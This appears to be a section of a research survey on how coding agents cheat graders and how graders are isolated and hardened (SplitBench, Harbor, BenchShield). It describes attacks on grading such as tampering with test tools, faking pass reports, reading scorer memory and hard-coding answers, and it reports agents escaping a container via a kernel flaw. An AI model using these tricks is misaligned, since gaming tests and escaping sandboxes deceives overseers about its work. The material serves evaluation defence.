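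The four honest failures make hidden tests less reliable for detecting cheating, but not necessarily for computing reward. A program that is too slow hasn't met the requirements, and a grader can reasonably give it no reward, but that failure doesn't show that its author cheated. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in training, likewise warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking.

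Gabor and colleagues also gave language models the problem and the submitted code and asked them to identify cheating and partial solutions. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, while GPT-4.1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. They concluded that hidden tests added little to such a judge, though the tests might save money as a first filter.

That conclusion rests on only 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. People reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked others, so the study could have missed cases that escaped every method. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with model judges, particularly on larger projects. They add that text in a submission can manipulate a judge more easily than it can manipulate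 a test. Gabor's team later tried newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but relied on the judge and left out the hidden tests, so the results for hidden tests apply only to the three agents from 2025.

### Less guidance and fewer successes

An agent also learns what its users want from visible tests, and hiding them removes that guidance. Zhao and colleagues measured its value by adding tests of combined features to the visible set while keeping the hidden tests the same. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The researchers suggest that extra tests help an agent that is capable of the work but doesn't know what is missing, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard.

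A designer can keep some of the guidance by showing the agent one set of tests and basing the reward on another. This is fair only if the description states everything the hidden tests check. Zhao and colleagues tried to ensure this by building the hidden tests only from features in the specification, and supplied a reference program that passes both sets.

Strict scoring is another drawback. A solution to a SWE-bench problem passes only if it passes every test, so an agent that fixes nine cases out of ten gets the same score as one that fixes none. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. If an agent has a 2% chance of passing, a group of eight attempts has about an 85% chance (0.98^8) of containing no passes, in which case the agent learns nothing from it. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give more feedback,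 but a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs would get a reward of about 0.95 no matter how many tests the designers added.

### Tests that reject correct work

When a test requires something the task description leaves out, an agent can comply if it can read the test but has to guess if the test is hidden. In February 2026, OpenAI cited flaws of this kind as one of its two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The other was that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training.

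The benchmark had already been through careful checking. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 problems, three to a problem, and kept 500. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.
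- 18.8% had tests for additional features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. But flaws like these make the two reasons worse in combination, because the hidden test then rewards memory. A model that remembers the original repair can supply the unstated name, while an equally able model that has never seen the repair fails.

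OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit by software agents and a researcher found that 200 of 731 tasks were broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. In one task, the description specified a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two.

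Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the tasks. In 141 of them the main defect was an unstated requirement, and in 34 it was insufficient tests. Most of the others had faults in the grading software or its environment. The engineers required the instructions to state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how to program it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to pass the tests by following the revised instructions.

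One task required the name "Sample" for an application whose folder was called "Sample.app", and no agent had solved it. Once the instructions said to leave out ".app", all five systems tried on it passed. The best system now solves 99.4% of the revised benchmark. Checking the 200 tasks that the audits had flagged took 23 engineers 404 hours, or about two hours per task, which would be expensive for a training set of many thousands of tasks.

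A smaller study found far fewer wrong rejections. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written repairs. Among 27 issues with repairs that had failed the tests, it found only one where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample was small, and METR looked for correct solutions that tests had rejected, whereas OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution.

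METR found a larger discrepancy in the other direction. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of these repairs didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were just badly written, which behavioural tests seldom detect.

### What more tests can and cannot fix

Researchers measure both kinds of error by running the tests on programs they already know to be right or wrong. *CodeContests+* (2025), for example, used 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, and recorded what share of the correct ones passed and what share of the incorrect ones failed.

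Adding tests can greatly reduce the number of incorrect solutions that are accepted. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests to a sample of programming problems, and the average share of incorrect solutions that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. Yu and colleagues used a language model to write tests that covered code the original tests had missed and tests to catch plausible but wrong repairs that still passed. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified (2,184 of 11,041) and lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had found 345 wrongly accepted repairs across two versions of SWE-bench.

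Incorrect repairs have also passed weak tests and entered real training data. Rajan examined 873 attempted repairs from a set used to train an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference repair on a case that the task described. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 60 repairs (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. Two further model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person checked these judgments.

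Generated tests are often faulty. Rajan found that the reference repair failed 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block wrong repairs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the new tests, before filtering, lowered the pass rate of supposedly correct solutions on 134 of 257 problems. Some of these tests had exposed real bugs in the solutions, and others were invalid.

Running each new test on a known solution catches many bad tests, but a test tied to the details of that solution still passes. Yu and colleagues checked their generated tests against the reference repair, then inspected the results by hand and found that tests for 53 of the 500 tasks still required details specific to that repair. They corrected these tests before reporting their main results. A better check is to have a second engineer solve the task from the description, as Dan and colleagues did, because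 this produces a solution independent of the first.

The risk of rejecting a correct program grows with the number of tests. Suppose each test has an independent 1% chance of rejecting a correct program. Going from 10 tests to 60 reduces the chance of accepting a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs from 60% to 5%, but it also reduces the chance of accepting a correct program from 90% to 55%.

When a problem has several valid answers, the grader can check whether an output meets the requirements instead of comparing it with one stored answer. In *CodeContests-O* (2026), more correct programs passed with this kind of checking, but slightly more incorrect ones did too. This kind of checking may also remove a reason to cheat. In EvilGenie, the agents hard-coded answers on two to four of the nine ambiguous problems, compared with at most three of the 145 clear ones. On some of the ambiguous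 problems, a correct program without hard-coded answers had almost no chance of passing.

Better tests do not always produce a noticeably better policy. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports that higher-quality tests improved the results of training on contest problems, but Zhang found little benefit in a controlled comparison on short Python problems. Zhang trained the same model with either about 3 original tests per problem or about 105 generated ones. The small set inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. However, when Zhang evaluated both trained models on new problems using the larger kind of test set, the one trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75.

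In Zhang's main experiment, about 48% of the solutions that passed only because of the weaker tests were confirmed to be wrong. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and the share of wrong solutions that earned a reward did not grow during training. The weak tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for gaps in the tests. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps, so the result may not hold for a stronger agent that trains for longer and has more chances to find what the tests miss.

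## How is a grader kept out of the agent's reach, and what does that cost?

Engineers keep a grader out of the agent's reach by controlling which parts of the agent's work reach the grader and where grading happens. They can run the tests in the workspace the agent leaves behind, copy the deliverable to a clean environment and test it there, or run the submitted code in one environment while a trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answers and grades the results. Each option protects the grader better than the one before but makes more tasks awkward to grade. In a trial on two existing benchmarks, the third option worked for 180 of 202 tasks and typically cost about $10 per task to set up.

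### Testing in the agent's workspace

An agent usually works in a container, a set of files and processes that the host computer keeps separate from everything else. Grading its work takes the fewest resources when the tests run in the same container. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench 2.0, can grade this way. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, the tests then have access to the agent's working directory and any tools it installed. Harbor's *Overview* specifies that the test script writes the reward to a file in the environment where the script runs.

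Restoring the original leap-year tests before grading protects only the tests. The agent has had half an hour to change the software that runs them. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent replaces a download utility. When the tests later use that utility, they install a version of the program that runs them which reports success whether or not the agent has solved the task.

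Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), keeps more of the grading outside the sandbox. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, the scoring code runs in the main evaluation process, and only the commands it sends to the sandbox run there. This is enough for a written answer, which the scorer can compare with a stored one. But to grade the leap-year repair, the scorer has to run the repaired program, and Houlamy and colleagues note that scorers typically do this in the sandbox the agent worked in. The scorer is then trustworthy, but its measurements come from an environment the agent controlled. Inspect supports several sandboxes per task, so a task author could test the program in a clean one, but the framework doesn't require this.

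Under METR's Task Standard, a format for evaluation tasks, the scoring code runs in the agent's container under a different user account. This protects the grader only if the agent cannot gain the other account's privileges. AISI warns Inspect's users not to rely on a restricted account to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may gain full control of its container.

### Testing a clean copy

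A designer can keep most of the agent's changes out of grading by moving only the deliverable to a separate environment. The SWE-bench harness, the software that grades SWE-bench tasks, prepares a container for each task, applies the agent's code changes and runs the project's tests. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair visual software, rebuilds the application, applies only the repair and runs hidden tests, so the agent's own tests and claims don't affect the grade.

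Harbor (2026) announced separate grading environments in May as an opt-in feature for task authors. Its documentation is inconsistent about which arrangement is now the default. *Core Concepts* lists the shared container as the default, while *Environment variables* labels the separate one "default". When the grading environment is separate, Harbor copies into it one standard output folder and any other files the task author has listed. The tests are already in the grading environment, so the agent's container never holds them.

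Someone has to decide which files to copy. Zeng and colleagues generate a first list automatically by running a known solution in a throwaway environment and recording which files it changes. Another valid solution might change different files, so the list may need correcting.

These choices affect training as well as evaluation. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* explains how to use Harbor tasks for reinforcement learning, where the test result becomes the reward. A Prime Intellect library also runs Harbor tasks and supports separate graders.

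A clean copy removes altered tools and leftover processes, but the submitted code still runs alongside the tests. The SWE-bench harness reads the results from a log that the tests print. Submitted code can print lines that look like passes, according to a note in the harness's code that Houlamy and colleagues point out. The harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, uses Harbor's separate environment but applies all the agent's changes there, including any that affect how the tests run.

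A separate grader also doesn't fix a poor measure of success. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), which tests agents on computer design, keeps its official simulator, workloads and scoring rules outside the agent's workspace. The agent can't edit them, but it can still tailor its design to the feedback it sees or exploit a difference between the score and the real design goal. The benchmark's developers check records of the agent's work for such behaviour.

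### Separating the test from the verdict

Programming contests have long had to run code from people who might cheat, and a 2021 survey of contest graders recommended keeping the trusted parts separate from the submissions. In November 2026, Houlamy and colleagues applied this principle to coding agents, which may change a whole environment rather than submit a single program. In their framework, SplitBench, a trusted grader holds the expected answers and never runs the submitted code. They call this grader the Oracle, but it is ordinary software, not a question-answering AI.

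| Framework | Where the submitted code runs | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor, shared | the agent's container | a test script in the same container |
| Inspect, as scorers typically use it | the agent's sandbox | a scorer outside, using what the sandbox returns |
| SWE-bench harness | a clean container | a program that reads the tests' log |
| Harbor, separate | a clean container | a test script in the same clean container |
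| SplitBench | a clean container for each group of tests | a trusted grader outside, which compares returned values with hidden answers |

Houlamy and colleagues illustrate the design with the slicing task from DeepSWE, in which "abcdef"[::2] has to return "ace". The agent must change the interpreter, the program that runs the task's small scripting language. In the original benchmark, one test file contains the inputs, the expected values and the code that compares them, and it runs alongside the agent's code. SplitBench separates these in seven steps:

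1. The agent edits the interpreter in its own environment. It can try any expressions it likes, but these trials don't count towards the verdict.
2. After that environment stops, SplitBench captures the files the agent changed in the interpreter's source folder, leaving out test files and compiled programs. These changes are the deliverable.
3. SplitBench copies the deliverable onto a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the interpreter.
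4. The trusted grader sends a challenge, which is a list of expressions such as "abcdef"[::2] without the answers. A small program called an adapter runs the new interpreter on each one.
5. The adapter returns the type and value of each result, such as a string containing "ace", without judging whether it is correct.
6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the right format and stays within fixed limits.
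7. The trusted grader compares the values with the expected ones. The attempt passes only if every result is right.

Step 2 would leave the replaced download utility behind because it lies outside the folders from which SplitBench captures files. SplitBench's design also allows for submitted code that takes over the adapter and returns any values it is written to return. Reporting that the tests passed would have no effect, because the trusted grader ignores such reports for the new feature. The code would have to return "ace" for an expression it first receives during grading. For a well-tested task, producing all the right values amounts to doing the task.

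The validation at step 6 protects the trusted grader from the data it receives. In one early conversion, the grader reserved memory based on a number reported by the submitted code, so a huge number could have exhausted the host computer's memory. A reviewer found the flaw, and every trusted grader now runs under a memory limit. A submission fails a test if the data it returns makes the grader crash or hang, or if the adapter crashes. A fault in the framework's infrastructure makes the attempt invalid, but never counts as a pass.

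Some tasks can be graded without running any submitted code. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find the winning chess moves in a picture of a board and write them to a file. SplitBench reads the file and compares the moves with the stored answer, skipping steps 3 to 5.

### The secret seed and the fresh environments

SplitBench keeps only the hidden data and a random seed secret. The hidden data is the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs. The person running the evaluation chooses a new seed for each run, and the trusted grader uses it whenever the original tests call for random inputs. An agent that has read all the grading code still can't predict those inputs or prepare a table of answers. Everything else, including the adapters and the grading rules, can be public.

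The slicing task doesn't need the seed, because its 12 original tests use 109 fixed inputs. DeepSWE has also published those tests, so a model might have memorized the answers during training. SplitBench can keep "ace" out of the test environment, but preventing a model from reproducing memorized answers requires unpublished test inputs.

SplitBench also runs each case in its own fresh environment, where a case is a test or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for a single program that works in both Python and C. The original grader tests the Python side first and then the compiled C side in the same container. The Python side can therefore replace the compiled program with one that prints the expected answer, so that the submission passes even if its C side doesn't work. SplitBench runs the two sides in separate environments,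 so the replacement has no effect.

The fresh environments also keep the challenges secret. The submitted code has to read a challenge to answer it, but has no network connection for sending the challenge elsewhere, and SplitBench destroys the environment when the case ends. The cases share only the work that doesn't depend on a challenge, such as building the interpreter. SplitBench does that work once and gives each case its own copy of the result.

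### A counterfactual that engineers can carry out

The comparison in this subsection is the author's own inference. Copying only the deliverable onto a clean baseline physically creates a counterfactual state, the one that would exist if the agent had changed nothing else, and grading starts from there. In terms of path-specific objectives, the deliverable is the permitted path, and the rest of the grading environment is the delicate part, held at its default.

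Counterfactual designs that deal with people can only estimate such a combination. Engineers can create it for software because they have an exact copy of the original environment, so they don't need to model how the agent's actions affected it.

A clean container is free of the agent's influence only when grading starts. The submitted code then runs and can change its surroundings, which is why SplitBench also moves the verdict elsewhere. The container also includes only what the engineers copied, so it doesn't undo changes the agent has made to a website or shared server that the grading uses.

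The clean copy also leaves out legitimate changes, just as a counterfactual user may lack a legitimate change of mind. For example, an agent might repair the leap-year program by installing a newer calendar library outside the project folder. The repair would work in the agent's environment but fail in grading, because the clean copy lacks the library. The test is fair only if the task instructions specify which changes will carry over.

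### Which tasks can use it

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and all 113 tasks of DeepSWE v1.1. They converted 68 and 112 of them respectively. The other 22 did not convert for the following reasons:

| Reason | Terminal-Bench | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Needs special privileges or system folders | 5 | 0 |
| Has to meet a speed target | 4 | 0 |
| Deliverable is a running process | 3 | 0 |
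| Deliverable lies outside any folder SplitBench can capture | 2 | 0 |
| Converted task would be too large | 4 | 0 |
| Benchmark's own solution fails its own tests | 1 | 1 |
| Needs more computing resources than the researchers had | 1 | 0 |
| Safety filter stopped the model doing the conversion | 1 | 0 |

The reasons in the first four rows, which account for 14 tasks, come from SplitBench's design. SplitBench captures files, so a server the agent left running disappears when its environment stops. Speed targets are a problem because the submitted code controls everything in the test environment, including any clock used to time it. SplitBench also removes special system privileges from the test environments, which rules out tasks that need them.

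Harbor has a partial solution for tasks in which the designers supply a running service, such as a database or web server, in a separate container. According to Harbor's *Artifact Collection*, Harbor stops the agent's container after the agent finishes, so that leftover processes can't interfere, and then collects evidence by reading files directly from the service's container. The same document cautions that this evidence is trustworthy only if the agent could not run its own code on the service. In a task with several steps, the agent's container has to keep running between them, so this protection applies only to the last step. The method also doesn't help when the agent has to build the service itself, because that service is part of the work being judged.

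### What a conversion costs

Claude Opus 5.5 did the conversions. One copy of the model rewrote the grading for each task, and another looked for ways to break the new grading until it could find no more. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled questions the instructions didn't answer.

The agents spent a median of just under two hours on each task. At public prices, the work would have cost about $3,000 in total, with a mean of about $17 and a median of about $10 per task. These figures exclude the agents that coordinated the project and later work when the researchers changed the conversion rules. Dan and colleagues' engineers also took about two hours per task to check faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro, but that was skilled human work. The engineers were also looking for a different kind of fault, since a SplitBench conversion deliberately keeps the original tests, including weak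 ones.

Each conversion also had to grade a set of trial submissions correctly. It had to pass the benchmark's own solution, fail an unchanged project, and give plausible but wrong solutions the same verdict as the original grader. It also had to fail submissions that tampered with the grading. SplitBench rejected all 429 of these, whereas the original graders accepted 230.

For the slicing task, the finished conversion includes about 300 lines of code to run the interpreter and 259 lines for the trusted grader. The second copy of the model found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, including at least one security problem in 67. Two of the 180 approved conversions still contained errors that let unsolved work pass. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person check each conversion unless someone has tested it with deliberate attacks.

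The slicing task has four cases, so training with a method that compares eight attempts would require starting 32 test environments and building the interpreter eight times for each comparison. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench for evaluation and did not train a model with it. SplitBench gives the agent no feedback from the tests, and its verdict is only a pass or a fail.

### Does the new grader agree with the old one?

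To compare the graders, Houlamy and colleagues ran two agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex. Each agent attempted every task twice with the original grader and twice with SplitBench. They then ran the other grader on a copy of the files from each attempt. They left out five tasks whose original tests check something a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

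The two graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. The 18 disagreements came from eight tasks:

- In 12 cases, the agent had edited existing tests to suit its program or written new ones that didn't compile. The original grader ran the agent's versions of the tests, and SplitBench ran the benchmark's.
- In 5 cases, all from one task, the original grader was wrong. The tests had crashed, and it counted them as passed.
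- In 1 case, the submitted program behaved differently from one run to the next.

Most of the disagreements therefore come from a difference that SplitBench introduces by design. The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven submissions, across two tasks, that SplitBench refused because they contained symbolic links (files that point to other files). The conversions should have accepted them, and counting all seven as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%. Another 19 comparisons are missing for other reasons, such as tests that never finished under either grader.

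High agreement between the graders also doesn't show that their verdicts are correct. A converted task keeps the original tests, so both graders accept any faulty work those tests miss. When the researchers attacked the converted tasks, most of the submissions that passed without solving the task did so because of gaps in those tests.

The extra restrictions had little effect on how often the agents passed or how long they took. Across both agents and both runs, they passed 525 of 718 attempts with the original graders and 517 with SplitBench. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the median attempt took 152 seconds with the original graders and 157 with SplitBench. For GPT 6.1 Sol, it took 279 and 280 seconds. Some agents may still fail tasks they would otherwise pass, because SplitBench turns off the model provider's web search and discards software installed outside the captured folders.

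### Regression tests still rely on trust

SplitBench doesn't apply its strict method to every test. Most DeepSWE tasks come with regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and a single task may have thousands. Converting each one so that a trusted grader could judge its values would have taken a lot of work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench therefore accepts the results that the project's own test software reports.

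Submitted code can falsify those reports, as it could with the original grader. A false report isn't enough to pass the task, because the trusted grader still checks the values for the requested feature, but it could hide damage the agent caused elsewhere while adding that feature. Houlamy and colleagues accept this risk because the regression tests cover behaviour that the agent was not asked to change. In training, this exception would leave an incentive to tamper, because an agent that finds it hard to add the feature without breaking anything might gain from a false report.

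### Why a stronger sandbox is not enough

Houlamy and colleagues distinguish an isolation mechanism, which enforces boundaries, from an access policy, which specifies what each environment may reach. A container is one isolation mechanism, but ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Docker offers a stronger mechanism for coding agents, which gives each agent a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

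Strengthening the mechanism doesn't help if the access policy already lets the agent interfere. In one case reported by METR, a model read the correct answer from the memory of the running program, where the scorer had already calculated it. In other attacks, the submission adds a file that changes how the tests report their results, or the Python half of a program replaces the C half. A virtual machine would enforce the same boundaries more reliably, but all of these attacks would still work inside it because they use access that the benchmark grants.

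A container's access policy can also change while its isolation mechanism stays the same. The settings that Inspect generates for a container block its network access. Custom settings from a task author replace these entirely, and AISI warns that Docker then allows outgoing internet connections unless the author blocks them. The container still isolates its processes as well as before, but the agent may be able to look up the answers.

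A good policy is also useless if the mechanism that enforces it fails. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape their container and take full control of the host machine. The same kind of escape would defeat every boundary in SplitBench, which also uses Docker containers. Its design relies on engineers to keep the mechanism patched, and would let them replace the containers with virtual machines.

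The agents in the OpenAI incident also bypassed network controls by exploiting flaws in a package server that they were allowed to use. A list of permitted destinations can't prevent this, because it doesn't control what the agent does once connected. SplitBench sends all requests to the model provider through a trusted program that, by default, blocks extra services such as file storage. It limits other connections to the sites the task allows. An agent could still misuse a permitted site, for example by reading a published solution there. Checking each request would prevent some of this misuse, but the checking program would have to decrypt the agent's traffic.

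## What cheating still gets past a separate grader?

A separate grader stops most cheating that works by changing the tests, the tools they run or the results they report. An agent can still cheat in five ways: finding the answers elsewhere, submitting work that interferes with the grading when run, satisfying a weak test without solving the task, benefiting from a grader that counts errors as passes, or breaking out of its isolated environment. In experiments on separate graders, attackers that could read the grading code still succeeded in between a quarter and nearly all of their attempts. But the researchers had told these attackers to cheat, which ordinary agents do much less often.

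### Before and after separation

Zeng and colleagues measured how separating the grader from the agent affects cheating on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They told three leading models to pass each task without solving it, and gave each model three attempts in every condition. The models first attacked the original graders, which shared the agent's container, and then separate graders, which ran in a clean environment and received only a listed set of files. Finally, they attacked the separate graders again after a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had spent up to 15 rounds finding and fixing weaknesses in them.

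Some attackers knew only the task. Others also received descriptions of eight publicly known attacks, or could read the grader's code. An attack counted as successful only if it earned full reward and a judge model confirmed that it was cheating. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, and the models' success rate when the researchers asked them to do the task honestly.

| Model | Grader | Honest success | Attack knowing only the task | Attack with known methods | Attack with the grader's code |
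|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | original | 90.5% | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | separate | 91.2% | 19.9% | 3.9% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | separate and repaired | 92.5% | 7.8% | 2.3% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | separate | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | separate and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
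| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 80.7% | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | separate | 81.4% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | separate and repaired | 79.1% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 40.2% |

Separating the grader worked best against the known attacks, which all tamper with programs or processes that the original grader shares with the agent. Attackers given descriptions of these attacks did worse against a separate grader than attackers that knew only the task, perhaps because they spent their time on methods that no longer worked.

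Separating the grader barely hindered attackers on its own if they could read the code. They could look for gaps in the tests and copy any expected answers written there without touching the grader. The repairs helped, but Claude Opus 5 still cheated successfully at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of the tasks.

These rates don't apply to Terminal-Bench as a whole, because the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could both solve honestly and cheat on.

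### Repairing the grader round by round

In each round of repair, GPT-5.6-Luna reads the current grader's code and gets three attempts to cheat. Access to the code helps to compensate for its being weaker than the models it is preparing for. If it succeeds, another copy of the model proposes a change to the tests, the agent's environment or the list of files that reach the grader. The change takes effect only if it passes three checks:

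1. A reviewing model confirms that the change doesn't weaken or hide the tests, or alter what counts as solving the task.
2. Every honest solution collected so far still passes.
3. A fresh copy of the model solves the task from the original instructions, without seeing the grader or the reference solution.

The last check can catch mistakes that the stored solutions miss. In a task to build an image classifier, one repair shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new honest solution then failed because it needed a file that the repair had removed from the list. The repairing model put the file back and kept its other defences.

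Claude Opus 5's honest success rate was 71.2% without any of the three checks and 91.2% with all three. Its attacks with the grader's code also succeeded less often without the checks, 57.5% of the time instead of 63.1%. A grader can therefore look more secure because it rejects more of everything, so the rate of blocked attacks means little without the honest success rate.

Claude Opus 5's success with the grader's code fell mostly in the first two rounds, from 96.1% to 76.8%, and then to 63.1% over the next thirteen. Repeated rounds also worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance, which left the rate at 83.3% with the checks and 72.5% without them. The single repair used less computing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repetition. But a repair can leave a weakness that shows up only when the repaired version is attacked. In one task,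 successive attacks disabled the function that compared results, supplied prepared answers for the test cases, and ended the tests early.

The loop stops when the attacking model can't find another way to cheat, which doesn't mean that the grader is secure. One task was to write a faster program for a graphics processor. After five repairs to the grader, the attacking model, GPT-5.6-Terra, failed three times and the loop recorded the grader as robust. Claude Opus 5 then found that it could do the calculation on a different processor, which the grader wasn't timing.

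The repairs cost an average of about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task, not counting the judge and reviewer models. They worked less well on 155 automatically generated tasks from another collection, SETA. Attackers who had the grader's code still succeeded in 66% to 74% of attempts on those tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate without cheating fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

An earlier version of the loop had more encouraging results on KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success rate of known attacks fell from 62% to 0%. The success rates of two stronger models that received no hints also fell to 0%, from 76% and 61%. But none of these attackers could read the grader's code. When Zeng and colleagues provided the code for 53 KernelBench tasks, attacks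 on the separate and repaired graders succeeded 44% to 81% of the time.

The earlier KernelBench repairs also had a weaker safeguard for honest work, because the researchers checked them only against a reference solution. The repairs blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code that the reference solution didn't use.

The two papers also give different counts of vulnerable tasks. Both report 3,632 successful cheating attempts by the same three models, but Zhong and colleagues list 323 of 1,968 tasks as affected, and the later paper lists 409 of 1,860. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The difference seems to come from how the researchers counted tasks, so both shares are rough estimates.

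### What got past SplitBench

SplitBench, which grades with a trusted program outside the test environment, rejected all 429 attacks prepared during the conversion of existing tasks. This is limited evidence that the grader is secure, because Houlamy and colleagues accepted a converted task only once it rejected every attack prepared for it.

Their separate attack campaign is a better test. Claude Opus 5.5 was told to pass the 180 converted tasks without solving them, and made two attempts on each. In one attempt, it was given only the task and SplitBench's general design. In the other, it could also read the task's grading code, but not the expected answers. The model's own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts, usually before it had built anything.

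| Result of completed attempts | General design known | Grading code known | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 117 | 126 | 243 |
| Passed through weak tests | 14 | 33 | 47 |
| Passed using only public answers | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Passed through a conversion error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All completed attempts | 139 | 168 | 307 |

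SplitBench rejected 84% of the attempts by attackers without the grading code and 75% of those by attackers with it. None of the 64 attempts that passed did so because of a flaw in the framework itself. Two agents independently classified the causes and disagreed about only one.

The automated review had missed both conversion errors. One conversion didn't grade the server that the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a comment in the grading code revealed the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues think a careful human reader would have noticed both.

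Weak tests let cheating through on 29 of the 68 converted Terminal-Bench tasks, but on only 5 of the 112 from DeepSWE. The framework was the same for both, so the quality of the original tests made a large difference.

A smaller campaign against the original graders suggests that SplitBench removed most of the successful cheating. Of the 96 attempts that the model's safeguards allowed to finish, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of these when the researchers regraded the same files. The safeguards interfered with the other 264 attempts, so the 96 may be unrepresentative.

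The 25% success rate against SplitBench isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 63.1% in the Terminal-Bench repair study. That study used tasks on which a weaker model could already cheat, and its attackers could read any expected answers in the test code. SplitBench's attackers couldn't see the answers and were told not to escape the container or gain extra privileges. They had only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, so more attempts might have found more weaknesses.

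### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

Separation is only one of several measures that can protect a grader. To compare them, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, first set out seven conditions for a trustworthy score:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Observation | Expected answers and other protected information stay hidden from the agent |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader |
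| Handoff | Only the declared deliverable passes from the agent to the grader |
| Reward provenance | The score comes from the grader's own output |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests never count as passes |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't reveal protected information or affect later episodes |
| Semantic adequacy | The evidence that the grader accepts means what the task intended |

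People then labelled 456 attempts that the researchers had selected from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and found cheating in 314. Because of this selection, and because some of the agents had been encouraged to cheat, the result isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat.

For each of the 178 tasks, the researchers asked whether a given measure would have made the recorded cheating impossible. They counted a task as protected on a condition only if the measure would have removed every recorded violation of that condition.

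| Measure used alone | Share of affected tasks protected |
|---|---|
| Running the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% on each of the first four conditions |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | most of separation's benefit for observation |
| Giving the agent an account with limited privileges | about half for observation and authority |
| Making the task files read-only | a third for authority |
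| Restricting access to the operating system's functions | 2% |
| Blocking outgoing network connections | 2% |

Separation was the only measure that removed violations of handoff, reward provenance, or release and reset. None of the six measures helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how the grader interprets what it receives. Blocking the network did little because most recorded cheating took place inside the agent's own environment.

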